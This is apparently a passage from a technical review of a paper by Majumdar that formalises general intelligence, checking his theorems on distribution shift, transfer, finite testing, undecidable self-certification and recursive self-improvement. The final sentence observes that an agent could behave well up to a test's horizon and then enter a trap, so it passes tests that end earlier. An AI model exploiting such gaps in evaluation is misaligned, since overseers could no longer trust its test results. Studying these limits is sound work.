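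$$\Pr_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\ge\theta\right]\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

With $\theta=0.8$ and $\delta=0.05$, the agent must score at least 0.8 on tasks that make up at least 95 percent of the distribution. It must also adapt to a new task after limited practice, benefit from experience with other tasks, combine skills, and lose little performance when tasks change in permitted ways. The remaining axioms require it to pursue high-level goals, gain from using tools, judge its own chance of success accurately, and obey constraints.

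Whether an agent qualifies as generally intelligent can depend on the task distribution $\mu$. A chess program that fails at everything else has breadth if nearly all the tasks are chess games. If a claim has to hold for every distribution over a finite set of tasks, the agent must be judged by its score on its worst task, because some distribution puts all its weight on that task. Majumdar concludes that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies a distribution or a limited class of them. This is right for his definition, although some distributions may be much more reasonable than others.

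### Small shifts, transfer and testing

Majumdar next considers changes in the task distribution. He measures the size of a shift by the largest change in the probability of any set of tasks. Suppose $\delta=0.05$ and an agent succeeds at every task it normally meets. If the distribution shifts so that a task it always fails makes up 6 percent of it, the agent fails 6 percent of the time and no longer has breadth. The theorem states that if the agent fails at some task in the family, then for any size above $\delta$ there is a shift of that size that removes its breadth.

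Majumdar describes these shifts as arbitrarily small, but the theorem covers only shifts larger than $\delta$. By definition, a shift of size 0.02 can't raise the failure rate by more than 2 percentage points. An agent that fails at 3 percent of tasks therefore stays within the 5 percent limit and keeps its breadth after any shift of that size. Only an agent already at the limit can lose breadth through an arbitrarily small shift.

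His theorem on robustness has a similar problem. It states that an agent isn't robust if a permitted change lowers its score too much on any set of tasks with positive probability. This is true only if the robustness axiom allows no failures. If the axiom allows failures on 5 percent of tasks and the change causes failures on only 1 percent, the agent still satisfies the axiom.

For transfer, Majumdar uses a known bound from learning theory. Suppose an agent practises on $n$ tasks drawn from $\mu$, and let $I$ be the amount of information about those tasks that it retains. On average, its score on the practice tasks differs from its expected score on new tasks from $\mu$ by at most

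$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 practice tasks, the difference is at most 0.1 if the agent retains 50 bits and 0.02 if it retains 2 bits. A smaller $I$ therefore guarantees a closer match between the two scores, which contradicts Majumdar's conclusion that practice results are unreliable evidence of transfer when $I$ is small. He also presents the result as a limit on generalising to other families of tasks, although the practice and new tasks both come from $\mu$.

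Majumdar also argues that no finite number of tests can settle whether an agent qualifies under every possible distribution. His proof treats a distribution without failures as indistinguishable from one where the agent fails more than 5 percent of the time, but a tester can easily tell these apart. At a failure rate of 6 percent, the chance of seeing no failure in 200 tests is about four in a million. The claim does hold for borderline cases, since no fixed number of tests can reliably separate a failure rate of exactly 5 percent from every slightly higher one.

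### Self-certification and finite budgets

Majumdar applies Rice's theorem to his definition and concludes that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether that agent is generally intelligent. An agent's own reasoning is also a program, so no agent can make this decision for all agents. He infers that recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly builds better versions of itself, is ill-posed if it relies on such a decision.

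An agent can still improve itself safely without judging all agents. It can consider a few successors and reject any it can't verify, much as a Gödel machine waits for a proof before it changes its program. It will miss some improvements, but it won't accept a bad successor as long as its proofs are correct.

There is also a gap in the proof. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever, while Majumdar's agents have to respect a finite budget. In the argument about copying, the agent could run $q$ for as long as necessary. With a limit of $t$ steps per action, the tester has to wait only $t$ steps to see what the agent does. Whether certification is undecidable therefore depends on which quantities have limits:

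| What has no limit | How an agent's competence can depend on whether $q$ stops | Can a program decide competence? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per action | It runs $q$ before its first action and acts well afterwards | No |
| Horizon | It runs one step of $q$ per action and acts well only after $q$ stops | No, if competence means a high long-run average reward |
| Number of tasks | On task $k$, it runs $q$ for $k$ steps and fails if $q$ has stopped | No, if competence means success at every task |
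| None of these | It can't run $q$ for long enough | Yes |

An agent that runs $q$ over an unlimited horizon also needs memory that can grow. If the number of tasks is unlimited, the computation limit must be finite for each task but increase with $k$.

Undecidability disappears when computation per action, the horizon, and the sets of tasks, actions and observations are all finite, and the probabilities and rewards are fractions that a program can calculate. For each action, a clock stops the agent's computation after $t$ steps and supplies a default action if the agent hasn't chosen one. The tester can then calculate the agent's exact score in a finite number of steps by running it on every possible sequence of observations in every task, multiplying each resulting score by its probability, and adding up the results.

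*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that without limits on the behaviour used to judge an agent, no program can approve every change that improves the agent and reject all others. If the running time and the number of proposed changes have known limits, a program can find an improvement, as measured by a score calculated within those limits, whenever the proposals include one.

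An exact check can still take far too long. With ten possible observations and a horizon of 20 steps, a single task has $10^{20}$ sequences of observations, and checking them at a microsecond each would take about three million years. Sampling is much faster, because about 26,500 independent runs are enough to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence, however many sequences there are. The tester can then certify an agent whose score is clearly above the required level, but not one whose score is close to it.

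An agent can't carry out the exact check on itself within a single decision, because running its own program to the time limit on one sequence would take all the time it has. It would have to spread the work over many decisions or leave it to a tester with more time. Either way, the result covers only the tasks and the horizon of the test, so an agent that behaves well for 1,000 steps and then enters a trap passes every test that ends at step 1,000.
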